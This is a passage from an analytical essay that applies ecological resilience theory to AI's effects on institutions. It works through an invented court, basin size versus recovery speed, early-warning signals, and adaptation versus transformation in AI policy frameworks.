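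Strong evidence for alternative stable states is uncommon even in ecology. *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) found that most studies reporting such states had used indirect methods, which left other explanations open. The decisive experiments require manipulating the system, which is seldom feasible for a whole reef or forest. Rocha and colleagues add that proving hysteresis means tipping a system and then recovering it, which is often impossible or unethical. Such an experiment on a country's courts would be unethical.

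One database contains more than 3,500 cases of regime shifts, of over 30 types. Each case must have a clear proposed feedback mechanism, which makes hysteresis possible but doesn't demonstrate it. Lakes were long a standard example, but recent work using data from many lakes found that a large number don't behave as the theory of two stable states predicts. This may be partly due to limited data, since researchers often have measurements of the nutrients in the water but not of the nutrients flowing in.

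Rocha and colleagues mention poverty traps, segregation and the collapse of cooperation among the social phenomena to which researchers have applied the theory. Poverty traps are perhaps the clearest case, because we can explain how low income, poor education and disease reinforce one another. Such mechanisms make a second stable state plausible for particular households or fisheries. They give much less support to the idea that a whole society has one, let alone to an estimate of how close the society is to it.

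The answer can also depend on what someone counts as part of the system. Some climate scientists doubt that summer sea ice in the Arctic has a tipping point because it shows no hysteresis, meaning the ice would return if the climate cooled. But if the system includes the species and cultures that depend on the ice, the loss is irreversible in practice, because those species and cultures would not return with the ice. Rocha and colleagues therefore count some gradual and reversible changes as regime shifts if reversing them would take longer than a human lifetime. On that view, AI could do lasting damage to a society that has only one stable state.

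## When a system recovers quickly but is close to collapse

A system with two stable states can recover quickly even if its basin is small. In the institution model, the return rate near the good state, x = 1, is r(1 − a), where a is the threshold. With r = 1 and a = 0.2, the rate is 0.8 per year and the largest loss the institution can survive is 0.8. With r = 4 and a = 0.8, the rate is still 0.8 per year, but the largest loss it can survive is 0.2.

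The two changes could easily happen together. The parameter r sets the pace of everything the institution does, so software might raise r while the loss of experienced staff raises a. This would be similar to what happened in the invented court. If r rose to 5, the return rate would be 1.0, and the institution would recover faster than before even though its basin would be a quarter as wide.

The next table gives the time each version of the institution needs to regain half of what a shock took away.

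| Loss caused by the shock | Years to regain half if r = 1, a = 0.2 | Years to regain half if r = 4, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| 0.19 | 1.22 | 4.51 |
| 0.25 | 1.38 | Never |

After a loss of 0.02, the recovery times differ by less than three weeks, which nobody would notice in real records. After a loss of 0.19, the institution with the narrow basin takes almost four times as long to recover, because the shock has left it just above the threshold, in the slow region that Ludwig and colleagues described. Records of medium-sized shocks could therefore reveal a narrow basin when records of small ones do not, but a shock large enough to reveal it is also nearly large enough to cause collapse.

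A high r speeds up collapse as well as recovery. With a = 0.8 and r = 4, the decline from 0.70 to 0.05 takes two and a half years instead of ten. Rehiring staff stops being enough for the government after less than two years, instead of nearly eight.

### Grass, timber and salmon

Holling argued in 1996 that people who manage land or fisheries for a steady yield often create, by accident, a system that recovers quickly but is close to collapse. On the semiarid grasslands of east and south Africa, herds of wild animals used to graze intensely for a while and then move on. One group of grasses had deep roots and could survive both grazing and drought. Another put more of its growth into leaves, which made it more productive but vulnerable to drought. The productive grasses spread between periods of intense grazing and declined during them, so both groups persisted.

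Cattle ranchers replaced the bouts with steady, moderate grazing. This gave the productive grasses a constant advantage, and the land yielded more. But as the deep-rooted grasses declined, the soil became less able to hold water. A drought that the old grassland would have survived could now turn the ranch into shrubland, and the change could be essentially irreversible.

Holling describes a similar pattern in salmon fishing on the west coast of North America. Hatcheries made catches larger and more predictable, so people invested in more fishing, which wiped out many of the less productive wild stocks. The industry came to depend on a few hatchery stocks, whose productivity then began to fall.

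In New Brunswick, in eastern Canada, foresters sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm in the 1950s and 1960s. The spraying kept trees alive and encouraged companies to build more pulp mills. It also left a moderate infestation across large, uniform stretches of forest, and Holling expected an outbreak worse than any before. Instead, the crisis came in the late 1970s, when an inventory showed that the forest could not supply the existing mills, partly because of the budworm and partly because of past logging. A new law then changed how the province licensed and managed its forests.

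These cases are good evidence that a system's routine performance can improve while the system becomes easier to push into collapse, but they are weaker evidence about how quickly it recovers. Holling reports high or steady output, and says only that engineering resilience "might be great" in such systems. Steady output doesn't show fast recovery, because a ranch can produce steadily for years either because it recovers quickly from dry spells or because no serious dry spell has come.

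### Why warm-blooded animals survive

Holling also looked for the pattern inside animals, using data on the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive. The range is about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded animals on land, whose temperature varies most. It is about 30 degrees for cold-blooded animals in water, because water smooths out changes in temperature, and about 20 degrees for birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature tightly. He concluded that reducing variability in part of a living system "inevitably leads to loss of resilience" in that part.

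"Inevitably" is a strong claim to base on three groups of animals that differ in many other ways. Holling also saw that if tight control leads to collapse, birds and mammals should have died out. They keep their bodies close to a lethal temperature and spend about ten times as much energy on metabolism as cold-blooded animals, yet they have been extremely successful.

His answer has two parts. First, warm-blooded animals have five different mechanisms for controlling temperature, including evaporative cooling and metabolic heat. None is very efficient, but they work over different, overlapping ranges, so one can take over where another weakens. Second, the variability is now in the conditions the animals live in instead of in their body temperature. Because their internal temperature is steady, they can stay active in heat and cold and live in places that cold-blooded animals can't. They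 have given up some resilience to changes in body temperature but cope much better with changes in the weather.

Whether tight control is a mistake depends on how people achieve it. Holling's ranchers and foresters relied on one rigid method and gradually stopped paying close attention to the land they managed. An agency that replaces four mediocre checks with one excellent program is making the same mistake, even if its monthly figures look good.

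### A forest model with a constant return rate

The institution model kept its return rate only because r rose at the same time as a. The Amazon rainforest model in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) keeps its return rate without two parameters having to change together. The paper also introduced basin stability, the measure based on random shocks.

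Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, which increases rainfall and helps more trees grow. In a dry region, forest can therefore persist only if enough of it is already there. Let C be the share of the land that forest covers, g its growth rate and m its death rate. Then

dC/dt = gC(1 − C) − mC if C is above a critical level

dC/dt = −mC if C is below it

Above the critical level, the forest settles at C = 1 − m/g. The slope of dC/dt at that point is m − g, so the return rate is g − m. The critical level doesn't appear in the formula, so the return rate stays constant as the critical level rises.

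For example, if g = 1 and m = 0.2, forest settles at 80% of the land and its return rate is 0.8. Suppose a drier climate raises the critical level from 20% to 70%. The largest loss the forest can survive falls from 60 percentage points to 10, but the forest still recovers from a small fire as fast as before. If the critical level then passes 80%, the forest state disappears.

The result depends on the model's simplifying assumption that growth stops abruptly at the critical level, so the threshold has no effect on the forest until the forest crosses it. In a real forest, growth might weaken gradually as the trees thinned out, and recovery could then slow. But Menck and colleagues say that the same result can occur in a pendulum with friction and a driving force, so an abrupt switch is not the only possible cause.

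The researchers also found cases where one measure improved while the other got worse. They simulated networks of 100 oscillators that had to stay in step, as the components of a power grid do. For these networks, the standard measure based on small disturbances was the range of connection strengths at which the network could stay in step, not its speed of return. As they rewired the networks from a regular ring towards random connections, this measure improved steadily, but basin stability fell exponentially. Real power grids are much more regular than they would be if designed to do best on the standard measure. The researchers conjecture that these grids evolved as a compromise between the two kinds of stability.

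### Critical slowing down

In many models, recovery does slow as the basin shrinks. If r stays at 1 in the institution model while a rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the return rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2 per year, and the return time grows from 15 months to five years. The return rate approaches zero as a approaches 1, a pattern researchers call critical slowing down.

Recovery usually slows as a system's equilibrium and its collapse threshold move closer together. The rate of change is zero at both points, so a smooth curve through them flattens as they converge, unless the whole curve becomes steeper at the same time. The slope at the equilibrium determines the return rate, so a flatter curve means a slower recovery. The forest model is an exception because its curve has a jump, and the institution is an exception when r rises.

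Slower recovery also shows up in ordinary data, so researchers can look for it without disturbing the system. Suppose small random shocks hit the institution every year. Each year's deviation from normal is then a fraction ρ of the previous year's deviation plus a new shock. This fraction is e^(−0.8), or 0.45, when the return rate is 0.8, and 0.82 when the return rate is 0.2. At the lower rate, a bad year is more likely to follow another bad year, which statisticians call higher *autocorrelation*. The deviations also grow, because old shocks linger while new ones arrive. Their variance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the variance of the shocks, so it rises from 1.25 to 3.03 times the shock variance as the return rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

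Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are the best-known *early-warning signals*. Kasirzadeh's call for early-warning monitoring of AI's effects would be much easier to meet if these signals worked reliably in societies. But they measure how quickly a system recovers, so they indicate a shrinking basin only if recovery slows as the basin shrinks. If r rises from 1 to 4 while a rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the basin shrinks but neither signal changes.

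### Yeast under different kinds of stress

The clearest experimental test of that condition used yeast. In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) grew populations on sucrose, a sugar that yeast cells break down outside themselves and share. A dense population feeds itself well, but a sparse one can't break down enough sugar and dies out. This gives the population a real threshold for collapse, which the researchers could measure.

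Each day they diluted the populations and moved them into fresh food. In one experiment they raised the dilution by 10% a day, starting from a factor of 500, which had the same effect as a rising death rate. In another they kept the dilution fixed and cut the sucrose by 20% a day. The populations passed their tipping points on about day 16 of the dilution experiment and day 20 of the sucrose experiment.

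The researchers looked for warning trends before each collapse using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. The coefficient of variation, the size of the fluctuations relative to the average population, rose clearly, with a tau of 0.71 under dilution and 0.59 under sucrose cuts. For autocorrelation time, which measures how long fluctuations persist, tau was only 0.27 and 0.09, and neither trend was statistically significant. Autocorrelation did increase in separate experiments that held conditions constant at different levels of stress. The yeast results therefore support the theory, but one of its two main signals was too weak to rely on while conditions were changing.

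Even this result required unusually good data. The researchers calculated both indicators each day by comparing 20 replicate populations. A country has no replicates, so anyone looking for the same signals there has to estimate them from its one history.

Dai and colleagues then measured the return rate and the size of the basin directly, defining the basin's size as the number of cells a population could lose without dying out. Each stress reduced both, but in different proportions. For the same loss of basin size, dilution slowed recovery more than sucrose cuts did, and salt, a third stress, fell in between. That explains why the warning was stronger under dilution. A population short of sugar could lose much of its basin and still recover fairly quickly from small disturbances.

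When the researchers compared populations under different stresses, they found a trade-off between the size of the basin and the speed of recovery. A system's basin could therefore shrink, making it more vulnerable to collapse, while its recovery sped up. They simulated such a change by lowering the dilution factor from 1,000 to 600 while cutting the largest population the food could support by 70%. The simulated yeast's basin shrank and its recovery sped up, so the usual warning signals would have faded as the danger grew. The researchers suggest that the same could happen to a wild population if people hunted it less but kept breaking up its habitat.

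They didn't test that path in living yeast, and in their single-stress experiments the size of the basin and the return rate always fell together. Someone who expects critical slowing down can fairly cite these experiments if AI affects an institution in only one way. But AI is likely to change several things at once. If it reduces the daily workload and removes the people who could handle a crisis, the situation resembles the simulation more than the experiments.

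### When recovery speeds up before a collapse

Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe a way for the usual warning signals to reverse. In the picture of a ball in a valley, if the valley becomes narrower but stays equally deep, its sides get steeper, so the ball returns to the bottom faster and its swings get smaller. But the edge is also closer, so random knocks carry the ball out sooner. If the valley becomes half as wide, the average time until the ball escapes falls to a quarter.

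One simulation modelled an animal population that needs a minimum density to survive and whose territory slowly shrinks. Across 5,000 runs, the variance and autocorrelation of the surviving populations fell by more than half. An observer who knew only about critical slowing down would have concluded that the populations were becoming safer, but all of them collapsed.

Titus and colleagues acknowledge that falling variance can also be a good sign, since a valley that deepens as it narrows may be safer than before. They think the dangerous kind could arise when parts of a larger system start to support one another. Each part then fails less often, but it takes fewer failures to bring down the whole system. Banks that share one fraud-detection system might be an example, if each bank has fewer small losses but a single fault is more likely to hit all of them.

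Kefi (2013) found that recovery can slow before smooth, reversible changes as well as before collapses, so a country whose recovery is slowing may be heading for a gradual change that it could later undo. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, expect no slowing before collapses caused by a sudden large shock, a chance run of random disturbances or a change too fast for the system to follow. Bigger random disturbances can also increase the variance even when the basin hasn't changed.

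A slowdown may also show up in only one part of a system. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, cite a model of young animals, adults and predators in which the warning appeared only in the number of young, and only when the disturbances affected the young specifically. Boettiger and colleagues conclude that researchers have to establish how a system could collapse before they use slowing down as a warning, and for a society this step takes most of the effort.

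Warning signals can also take a long time to measure. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation, and a trend requires several estimates. An annual survey of public trust would take 30 to 50 years to produce a single estimate. Daily share prices would provide enough data within months, but they reflect a market's quick reactions and may miss a slow loss of trust. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, add that a system that responds slowly needs a longer record, so the signals are hard to detect when outside conditions change quickly. This would make AI's effects on institutions hard to monitor if institutions respond slowly while AI changes quickly.

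### What a quick recovery is evidence of

A recovery establishes a minimum size for the basin. If an institution loses 15% of its function and recovers, its basin extended at least that far in that direction at that time. This minimum comes from the size of the shock, and the speed of the recovery adds little information. The American share index regained half of its 14% fall within seven trading days in 2001, which shows that the market could then absorb a 14% fall. It doesn't show that the market could have absorbed a 40% fall, or that it could absorb the same shock today.

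Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, points out that recovery rates also matter for ecological resilience when shocks come often. Suppose the institution with the narrow basin, a = 0.8, loses 0.03 of its function every year. With r = 4, its function never falls more than about 0.07 below full. With r = 1, it recovers too little between shocks, and the ninth one pushes it below the threshold. If AI helps hospitals or courts recover faster from everyday trouble, it may prevent this kind of collapse. Faster recovery would not help the institution survive a single loss of 0.25, which causes collapse at either value of r.

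When a government reports that its services now recover from outages in hours instead of days, the improvement is real and protects against a steady run of small outages. But it is hardly evidence against the claim that AI has made those services easier to push into collapse, because the same software could have caused both changes. Slower recovery would be a reason to investigate, though it could have a harmless cause. In either case, someone has to examine what keeps the threshold where it is. For the invented court, that means counting the judges who could handle a surge of difficult cases, as well as timing how quickly the backlog clears after a burst pipe.

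## Resilience as the capacity to adapt or transform

Counting the court's experienced judges is useful only if someone can act on the result, which in the invented region is the judicial council's job. Imagine a second region whose court has the same backlog, return rate and threshold, but whose council meets once a year and has no money. The two courts have equal engineering and ecological resilience. Most people would still rather depend on the first court ten years from now, because its council may be able to stop the threshold from falling.

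This ability is the region's adaptive capacity. Walker and colleagues call it *adaptability* and treat it as separate from resilience. They call transformative capacity *transformability*.

### Keeping a court and replacing one

After the ten years of retirements, the flood's 8,000 extra cases raise the court's backlog from 10,000 to 18,000, past the threshold of 16,000. If nobody acts, the backlog grows towards 60,000.

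The council's quickest response is to change the court's state by reducing the backlog directly. Suppose it hires temporary judges as soon as the building reopens, and they cut the backlog by 2,500 cases, to 15,500. The backlog is then below the threshold, so the court's own feedbacks keep reducing it. If the backlog behaves like the institution model, it grows slowly when it is just above the threshold. That gives the council some time to act, but every month of delay adds to the cases the temporary judges must clear.

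The council could instead raise the threshold before the flood comes, perhaps to 22,000, by setting up a reserve of retired judges who agree to return in a crisis. Or it could make the threshold harder to reach. If judges hold hearings online while the courthouse is shut, the flood might add only 5,000 cases.

| What the council does | Backlog after the flood | Threshold | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
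| Nothing | 18,000 | 16,000 | Slides towards 60,000 |
| Hires temporary judges, who cut the backlog by 2,500 | 15,500 | 16,000 | Recovers |
| Keeps a reserve of retired judges | 18,000 | 22,000 | Recovers |
| Holds hearings online during the flood | 15,000 | 16,000 | Recovers |

Walker's group adds a fourth kind of response, managing influences from larger and smaller scales. For example, the council might persuade the ministry to start replacing judges again, or get neighbouring regions to take some of the cases.

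All of these count as adaptation, but some last longer than others. The temporary judges leave the threshold at 16,000, so the next flood causes the same emergency. The reserve also protects the court against later floods, though someone has to pay for it in years without one. Walker and colleagues draw the same contrast for a murky lake. Managers can chemically bind the phosphate in the water, which may return the lake to its clear state but doesn't change the basins. If farmers reduce the phosphorus in the surrounding soil, the murky basin shrinks.

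Suppose parliament permanently stops paying for new judges, and the threshold is on course to fall below 10,000. Temporary help can't save the court for long. The council might set up arbitration panels that trade associations pay for, and a fund that compensates injured people without a trial. The backlog would no longer describe this system, so someone would have to track how much money is in the fund and how many losing parties obey the arbitrators, each of which could have its own threshold. This is transformation in Walker's sense. The 2004 paper counts even the creation of a new basin as adaptability, but a transformation introduces new variables, which define a new landscape of basins.

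The paper's real example comes from southeastern Zimbabwe. After decades of cattle ranching, the land had become worse for livestock and the terms of trade had declined. A severe drought in the early 1980s triggered a change from many separate ranches to a few wildlife conservancies. The ranchers removed the livestock and fences and managed the land together for tourism and hunting. But Walker and colleagues also cite Zimbabwe as a place where an autocratic regime at a higher level dragged a transformed system back. People who are able to transform their own district can still have the change undone by someone with more power.

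Adaptive and transformative capacity can also compete. Money the council spends on the reserve of judges can't go to trying out arbitration, and the better the council keeps the old court running, the weaker the case for replacing it will look. Walker's group acknowledges this tension without resolving it. They speculate that transformability depends on varied skills and occupations, trust, a variety of institutions and good communication between levels, and that some of these attributes probably help with adaptation too. The list is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

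They suggest planning with scenarios. In the Northern Highlands of Wisconsin, a group of residents and scientists imagined four transformed versions of their region. In one, it became a tourist theme park, and in another, people moved there after terrorism in Chicago. Local media covered the scenarios widely, and residents debated them. This is some evidence that scenarios can get people thinking about drastic change, but it doesn't show that the region became better at carrying out such a change.

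### Two versions of the distinction

*Resilience Thinking* (Folke, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010), which Walker also co-wrote, revised these definitions because discussion of the 2004 paper had exposed some confusion. It defines resilience as the capacity to keep changing and adapting while staying within critical thresholds. Adaptability is now part of resilience, and transformability is the capacity to cross thresholds into new paths of development.

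If adaptability is part of resilience, as in the first revision, then evidence that AI makes officials worse at learning is also evidence that it reduces resilience. Under the 2004 definitions, it is evidence only of lower adaptability, and someone would also have to show that the officials' learning was keeping the system away from a threshold. A writer who measures learning under the revised definition and draws conclusions about resilience under the 2004 one has skipped that step.

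The second revision changes what counts as transformation. Suppose the court has already collapsed, with 60,000 undecided cases, and the council hires enough judges to bring the backlog back down to 10,000. Under the 2004 definition, this is adaptability, which included deliberate moves from one basin to another. Under the 2010 wording, read literally, it is transformation, because the court has crossed a threshold. The older usage works better here because the council has restored the court people had before, and a council that can do this might not know how to build anything else.

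Other writers distinguish adaptation from transformation by the amount of change. Redman, of Arizona State University, describes adaptation as incremental and transformation as major and potentially fundamental. But the amount of change doesn't always match the kind of change. Doubling the number of judges would be a major change that leaves the court the same kind of institution. Letting software issue final rulings in small claims might barely affect the budget, yet it would change who holds judicial power.

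### The same function, structure and identity

Walker and colleagues define a resilient system as one that can absorb a disturbance, reorganise, and keep "essentially the same function, structure, identity, and feedbacks". They admit that the line between a closely related system and a fundamentally altered one can be fuzzy. Another problem is that a system can meet some of these four criteria and fail others.

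Suppose software comes to decide nearly all civil claims, and a judge signs the rulings in batches. The court still settles disputes, and faster than before, so its function seems intact. Its structure has changed, because most of the judges and clerks have gone. It also has new feedbacks, since lawyers learn which phrasing gets better results from the software and all start to write the same way. People might disagree about whether it has kept its identity. A minister might say that the court has adapted well, while a company that only wants its debts collected might not notice any change. A constitutional lawyer might say the court has collapsed, because no independent person weighs the evidence any more. All three could agree about the backlog, the staffing and the software, but they disagree about which features of the court had to survive.

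The same difficulty comes up outside institutions. If floods drive every resident of a coastal village inland and they settle there together, one observer might call the community resilient while another might say the village no longer exists.

This makes transformation harder to measure than anything in the earlier sections. A return rate compares values of one variable at different times, and a basin's width is the distance between two values of the same variable. When a compensation fund replaces a court, the two systems have no variable in common, so there is no distance to calculate. Folke's group notes that the mathematics of basins doesn't easily account for systems whose nature changes over time.

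One way around this problem is to choose a function that both systems are supposed to perform. For example, if the court paid 70% of valid injury claims within a year and the fund pays 85%, the transformation has improved that function. But the answer depends largely on the choice of function. The share of injured people who get a public hearing, for instance, would have fallen to zero.

Folke and colleagues argue that transformation at small scales enables resilience at larger ones. For example, closing a failing regional court might help keep a country's legal system going, and the closure would then count as both the end of one system and the survival of another. Their largest example, in a chapter of *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, is the relatively stable climate of the last 10,000 years. They think keeping it will probably require profound change in society, and people's very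 resilient habits are an obstacle to that change.

Anyone who claims that a society has adapted to AI, or has failed to, should specify beforehand what must persist and at what scale. Otherwise, supporters can call any outcome adaptation, critics can call it collapse, and no evidence could show that either is wrong.

### How AI policy papers use the word

AI policy papers have mostly adopted the language of adaptation and transformation, but they tend to merge the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts measures for building resilience by what they do:

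- Resistance measures make a shock less likely or less severe before it occurs.
- Absorption measures keep critical functions going during the shock.
- Recovery measures help to restore normal function afterwards.
- Adaptation measures "transform societal systems to reduce vulnerability to future shocks".

The definition of adaptation thus includes the word "transform". For cyberattacks, the examples of adaptation are incident reporting and incentives for better security. For job losses, resistance could mean monitoring which occupations are at risk, absorption unemployment insurance, recovery retraining, and adaptation lifelong-learning programmes. These may all be good ideas, although the Safety Report itself says there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work for AI. But none of them resembles replacing cattle ranches with wildlife conservancies. They would help people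 keep an economy based on paid jobs, but wouldn't help much if keeping it became impossible.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts the same four verbs and adds "identify" before them. Its goals include helping institutions recover from disruptions and teaching the public to recognise AI propaganda and scams.

Gandhi and colleagues come closer to the ecologists' scheme. Their review of earlier research describes the short-term capacity to cope with a shock, the longer-term capacity to plan and adjust (adaptive capacity), and the capacity to create new pathways for a whole system, which can require fundamental institutional change (transformative capacity). But in their own framework for countries, they include transformative capacity in adaptive capacity "for now" and add a separate category for background vulnerability.

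Their indicators of transformative capacity for cyberattacks are active cyber defence, AI-driven threat prediction and continuous training. In Walker's terms, these would mostly move a threshold or make it harder to reach. A country could score well on all of them without being able to replace an institution that had stopped working. A combined score for adaptive capacity also can't show whether a country is good at preserving a system or at changing it, so it hides the tension they acknowledge between the two.

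The 2026 extension to companies keeps the same arrangement. Simons and colleagues describe societal resilience as the capacity to absorb the impact of a shock, adapt to changing risks and transform people's access to resources. Of their 16 indicators, four are for vulnerability, four for coping and eight for adaptive capacity. Two of those eight are labelled transformative. One is whether a company provides AI tools that help defend others, and the other is whether its customers can control the AI agents they run.

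They admit that the line between adaptive and transformative often depends on an arbitrary judgment of how much impact a technology has. In their example, a platform for controlling AI agents is adaptive if it reduces failures, and could be transformative if it reshapes society by helping trusted agents spread widely. Under that test, nobody can classify the platform until it has succeeded or failed in the market. In this framework, the wide reach of a company's agents is also a source of vulnerability, so one successful product could add to both resilience and vulnerability.

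The indicators were tested on 21 public Microsoft documents by searching for 306 keywords and reading the matching passages. Coverage was best where resilience fitted the company's product strategy, such as security products and verifying an agent's identity. It was weaker for commitments that might cost Microsoft money, such as fixed red lines, emergency shutdown and remedies for people its agents harm. Yet the indicator for risk thresholds had 25 matching passages, more than any other the paper lists, so a company can evidently write a lot about thresholds without committing to stop when it reaches one. The test covers only what Microsoft discloses, so it can't establish what the company does in practice.

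### Adaptation as a loop with a deadline

An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), defines resilience more narrowly as a society's capacity to adapt, which makes the term easier to use. It also notes that the word has other standard meanings. To adapt, a society must repeat three steps: assess the risks from AI, work out possible responses, then carry them out and measure whether they work. People do this deliberately, whereas Holling's adaptive cycle describes how systems pass through growth, conservation, release and reorganisation whether or not anyone intends it.

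"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" uses "adaptation" for anything that reduces harm from AI without changing which capabilities developers create or how those capabilities spread. Adaptation can happen at three stages. A government worried that people are losing control to AI decision-makers could restrict automation in high-stakes roles (avoidance), require human oversight of the decisions AI still makes (defence), or remove harmful AI systems from their roles (remedy).

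One way to measure adaptive capacity is to compare how long people take to complete the loop with how long they have. Suppose the court's threshold falls steadily from 30,000 to 16,000 over ten years, or by 1,400 a year. To survive a flood that adds 8,000 cases, the court needs a threshold above 18,000, which it loses after about eight and a half years. If the council takes five years to notice the decline, choose a remedy and carry it out, it must start within the first three and a half years.

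If the threshold instead falls twice as fast, it reaches 18,000 after just over four years, and the council is too late even if it starts on the first day. The council is as capable as before but has less time. AI could therefore prevent a society from adapting either by making people worse at the loop or by changing conditions faster than they can complete it. Evidence that officials are as competent as ever would count against the first possibility but not the second.

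Bernardi and colleagues also worry about pace. They observe that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. They attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination. They warn that some harms may become permanent if nobody interrupts them early. For instance, a sudden disruption of the labour market could make a country unstable, which would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation.

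But people can complete the loop quickly and still watch the wrong variable. The chapter in *Community Resilience to Climate Change* describes the Goulburn-Broken catchment in Australia, where farming brings in a quarter of Victoria's export earnings. People there have kept solving problems and adapting to change while linking the region to global markets. Meanwhile, clearing native plants and irrigating heavily have raised the water table and caused severe salt problems. The region now faces thresholds it may not be able to cross back over. Folke's group concludes that adaptation can be socially desirable and still make a system vulnerable.

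Adaptive capacity, like engineering resilience, can therefore rise while ecological resilience falls. An organisation that uses AI to adjust more quickly to new problems may be in the same position as the Australian farmers, especially if each adjustment makes it more dependent on the same software.

If the catchment does need to transform, Folke and colleagues think changing all of it at once would probably cost too much or meet too much opposition. In *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, they suggest a series of smaller transformations that people can learn from. They contrast this with forced transformation, which usually starts at a larger scale than the one people are managing and is likely to be beyond local influence. By the same logic, a council preparing for the end of its court might first try arbitration on one type of claim while the court was still working.

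### Who adapts, and who benefits

The council could also bring the backlog down after the flood by raising the fee for pursuing a claim until 2,500 people drop their cases. The backlog would fall to 15,500, as it did with the temporary judges, and the court would recover. The two policies have the same result in the model. But the people who drop their cases are likely to be those with the least money, and the court would recover because they lost access to it.

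Social scientists have objected to resilience theory partly because it makes differences like this easy to miss. In *Why resilience is unappealing to social science*, Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues (2015) show that researchers in five social science disciplines use the theory less than those in ecology and environmental science. They blame its ambition to unify the sciences under one set of concepts, and would prefer researchers to draw on several approaches, including social science's own ideas about agency, power and conflict. The fee example is a better reason for concern than low uptake among social scientists, which doesn't show that the theory is wrong about societies.

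Côte and a co-author make the related argument that power and competing values are part of how a system of people and nature works, so researchers can't treat them as outside influences. At the court, someone chose between a fee and temporary judges, and a full explanation of the court's recovery has to include the reason for that choice.

*A social theory of resilience*, which takes a Marxist approach, turns the objection into questions about who adapts, why, and to what. These questions are useful for examining AI policy. In the Safety Report's labour-market example, workers do most of the adjusting, through retraining and lifelong learning. Bernardi and colleagues' definition takes the development and spread of AI as fixed, although they want adaptation to complement controls on AI systems, not replace them. Simons and colleagues found that, at Microsoft, guidance on recommended uses shifted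 responsibility for safe deployment to customers.

Neocleous takes the more radical view that resilience is by definition "against resistance". According to *The contribution of a complex systems-based approach to progressive social resilience*, he thinks the whole discourse is opposed to the idea that communities should resist political oppression. On this view, teaching people to cope with an injustice helps to prolong it.

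Walker's group of resilience researchers said in 2004 that resilience is not always good, and that people sometimes have to overcome a system's resilience to change it. This answers the charge that the theory approves of whatever persists. In their terms, a resistance movement is trying to push a bad system out of its basin, which is consistent with the theory. A later paper, *The need for general adaptive capacity*, sets aside the question of whether it is good to be resilient, and accepts that resilience is a highly political concept.

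Brand and Jax suggested keeping the word "resilience" for ecosystems instead. Folke and colleagues disagreed, because they think many recurring problems in managing natural resources arise when people fail to see how closely societies and ecosystems are linked. But they left open what effects power and political relations have, and whether identity and core values are slow variables that limit how far a society can adapt. The Global Resilience Partnership's *Resilience Science Must-Knows* (2025) lists nine principles for building resilience. One is to balance coping, adapting and transforming, and others are to negotiate trade-offs and address imbalances of power.

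Power is easier to add to a list of principles than to a model. For the court, a researcher could add a second variable, such as the share of households that can afford to sue, which would immediately separate the fee from the temporary judges. But someone has to decide to include that variable, and if the council decides, it is judging its own policy. Gandhi and colleagues concede a version of this point about their own framework, saying that it matters who decides which risks to include and that the affected communities should take part.

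The replies also leave a problem for the erosion argument, because an organization's adaptive capacity can be bad for almost everyone else. Simons and colleagues mention a recession-proof tobacco company, which could manage its own risks very well while selling a harmful product. A censorship office that learns quickly from its failures is a more serious case. If AI made the office slower to learn, its adaptive capacity would fall, and most people would welcome the loss. Citizens under such a government would want little adaptive capacity for it and plenty of transformative capacity for themselves. A single score for the country's resilience would count both the government's adaptive capacity and the citizens' transformative capacity as strengths.

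## The adaptive cycle and panarchy

In Holling's *adaptive cycle*, a system loses ecological resilience as an ordinary result of growing and becoming efficient, and it may regain some by breaking down and starting again. The loss doesn't require a mistake like the one in the invented court, which lost ecological resilience because a ministry stopped replacing its judges.

Holling worked out the cycle from ecosystems in the 1980s. In the 2002 book *Panarchy*, he, Lance Gunderson and others extended it to societies.

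### Four phases

The model follows three properties of a system. *Potential* is its accumulated stock of resources, such as timber, savings, skills or trust, which it could put to new uses. *Connectedness* is how tightly its parts depend on one another. Resilience, in this model, means ecological resilience. Allison and Hobbs (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptive Capacity, and the “Lock-in Trap”*, give the level of each property in each phase:

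| Phase | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth (r) | Low | Low | High |
| Conservation (K) | High | High | Low |
| Release (Ω) | Low | High | Low |
| Reorganisation (α) | High | Low | High |

Here r is the name of a phase, not the parameter r in the institution model.

During *growth*, resources are easy to get and few links restrict their use. After a forest fire, fast-growing pioneer plants take over the bare ground. A storm may flatten some of them, but the young forest soon fills the gaps.

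During *conservation*, slower-growing species replace the pioneers and the forest accumulates wood. Growth slows because maintaining what is already there takes a larger share of the resources.

Late in this phase, the same links make a system efficient, rigid and fragile. Suppose a sawmill buys all its logs from one forest and sells all its planks to one builder. Nobody pays for spare stock or looks for other suppliers, so the planks are cheap. But the mill can't easily switch to another product, and if the forest burns, the mill and the builder both stop work. Holling (2004), in *From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds*, adds that the people who control accumulated wealth build more and more connections to sustain it, which leaves little time or money to explore alternatives.

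*Release* begins when a fire, a pest or a price crash hits a system in this condition. Connectedness is still high, so the damage can spread along the links before it breaks them. The system loses much of its stored potential.

During *reorganisation*, whatever remains becomes available for new uses. Nutrients from the dead trees feed seedlings, and bankrupt farms come up for sale. Newcomers and new ideas have a better chance than usual because few links are left to restrict them. The result depends heavily on what arrives from outside, such as which seeds land on the burnt ground and how much rain falls.

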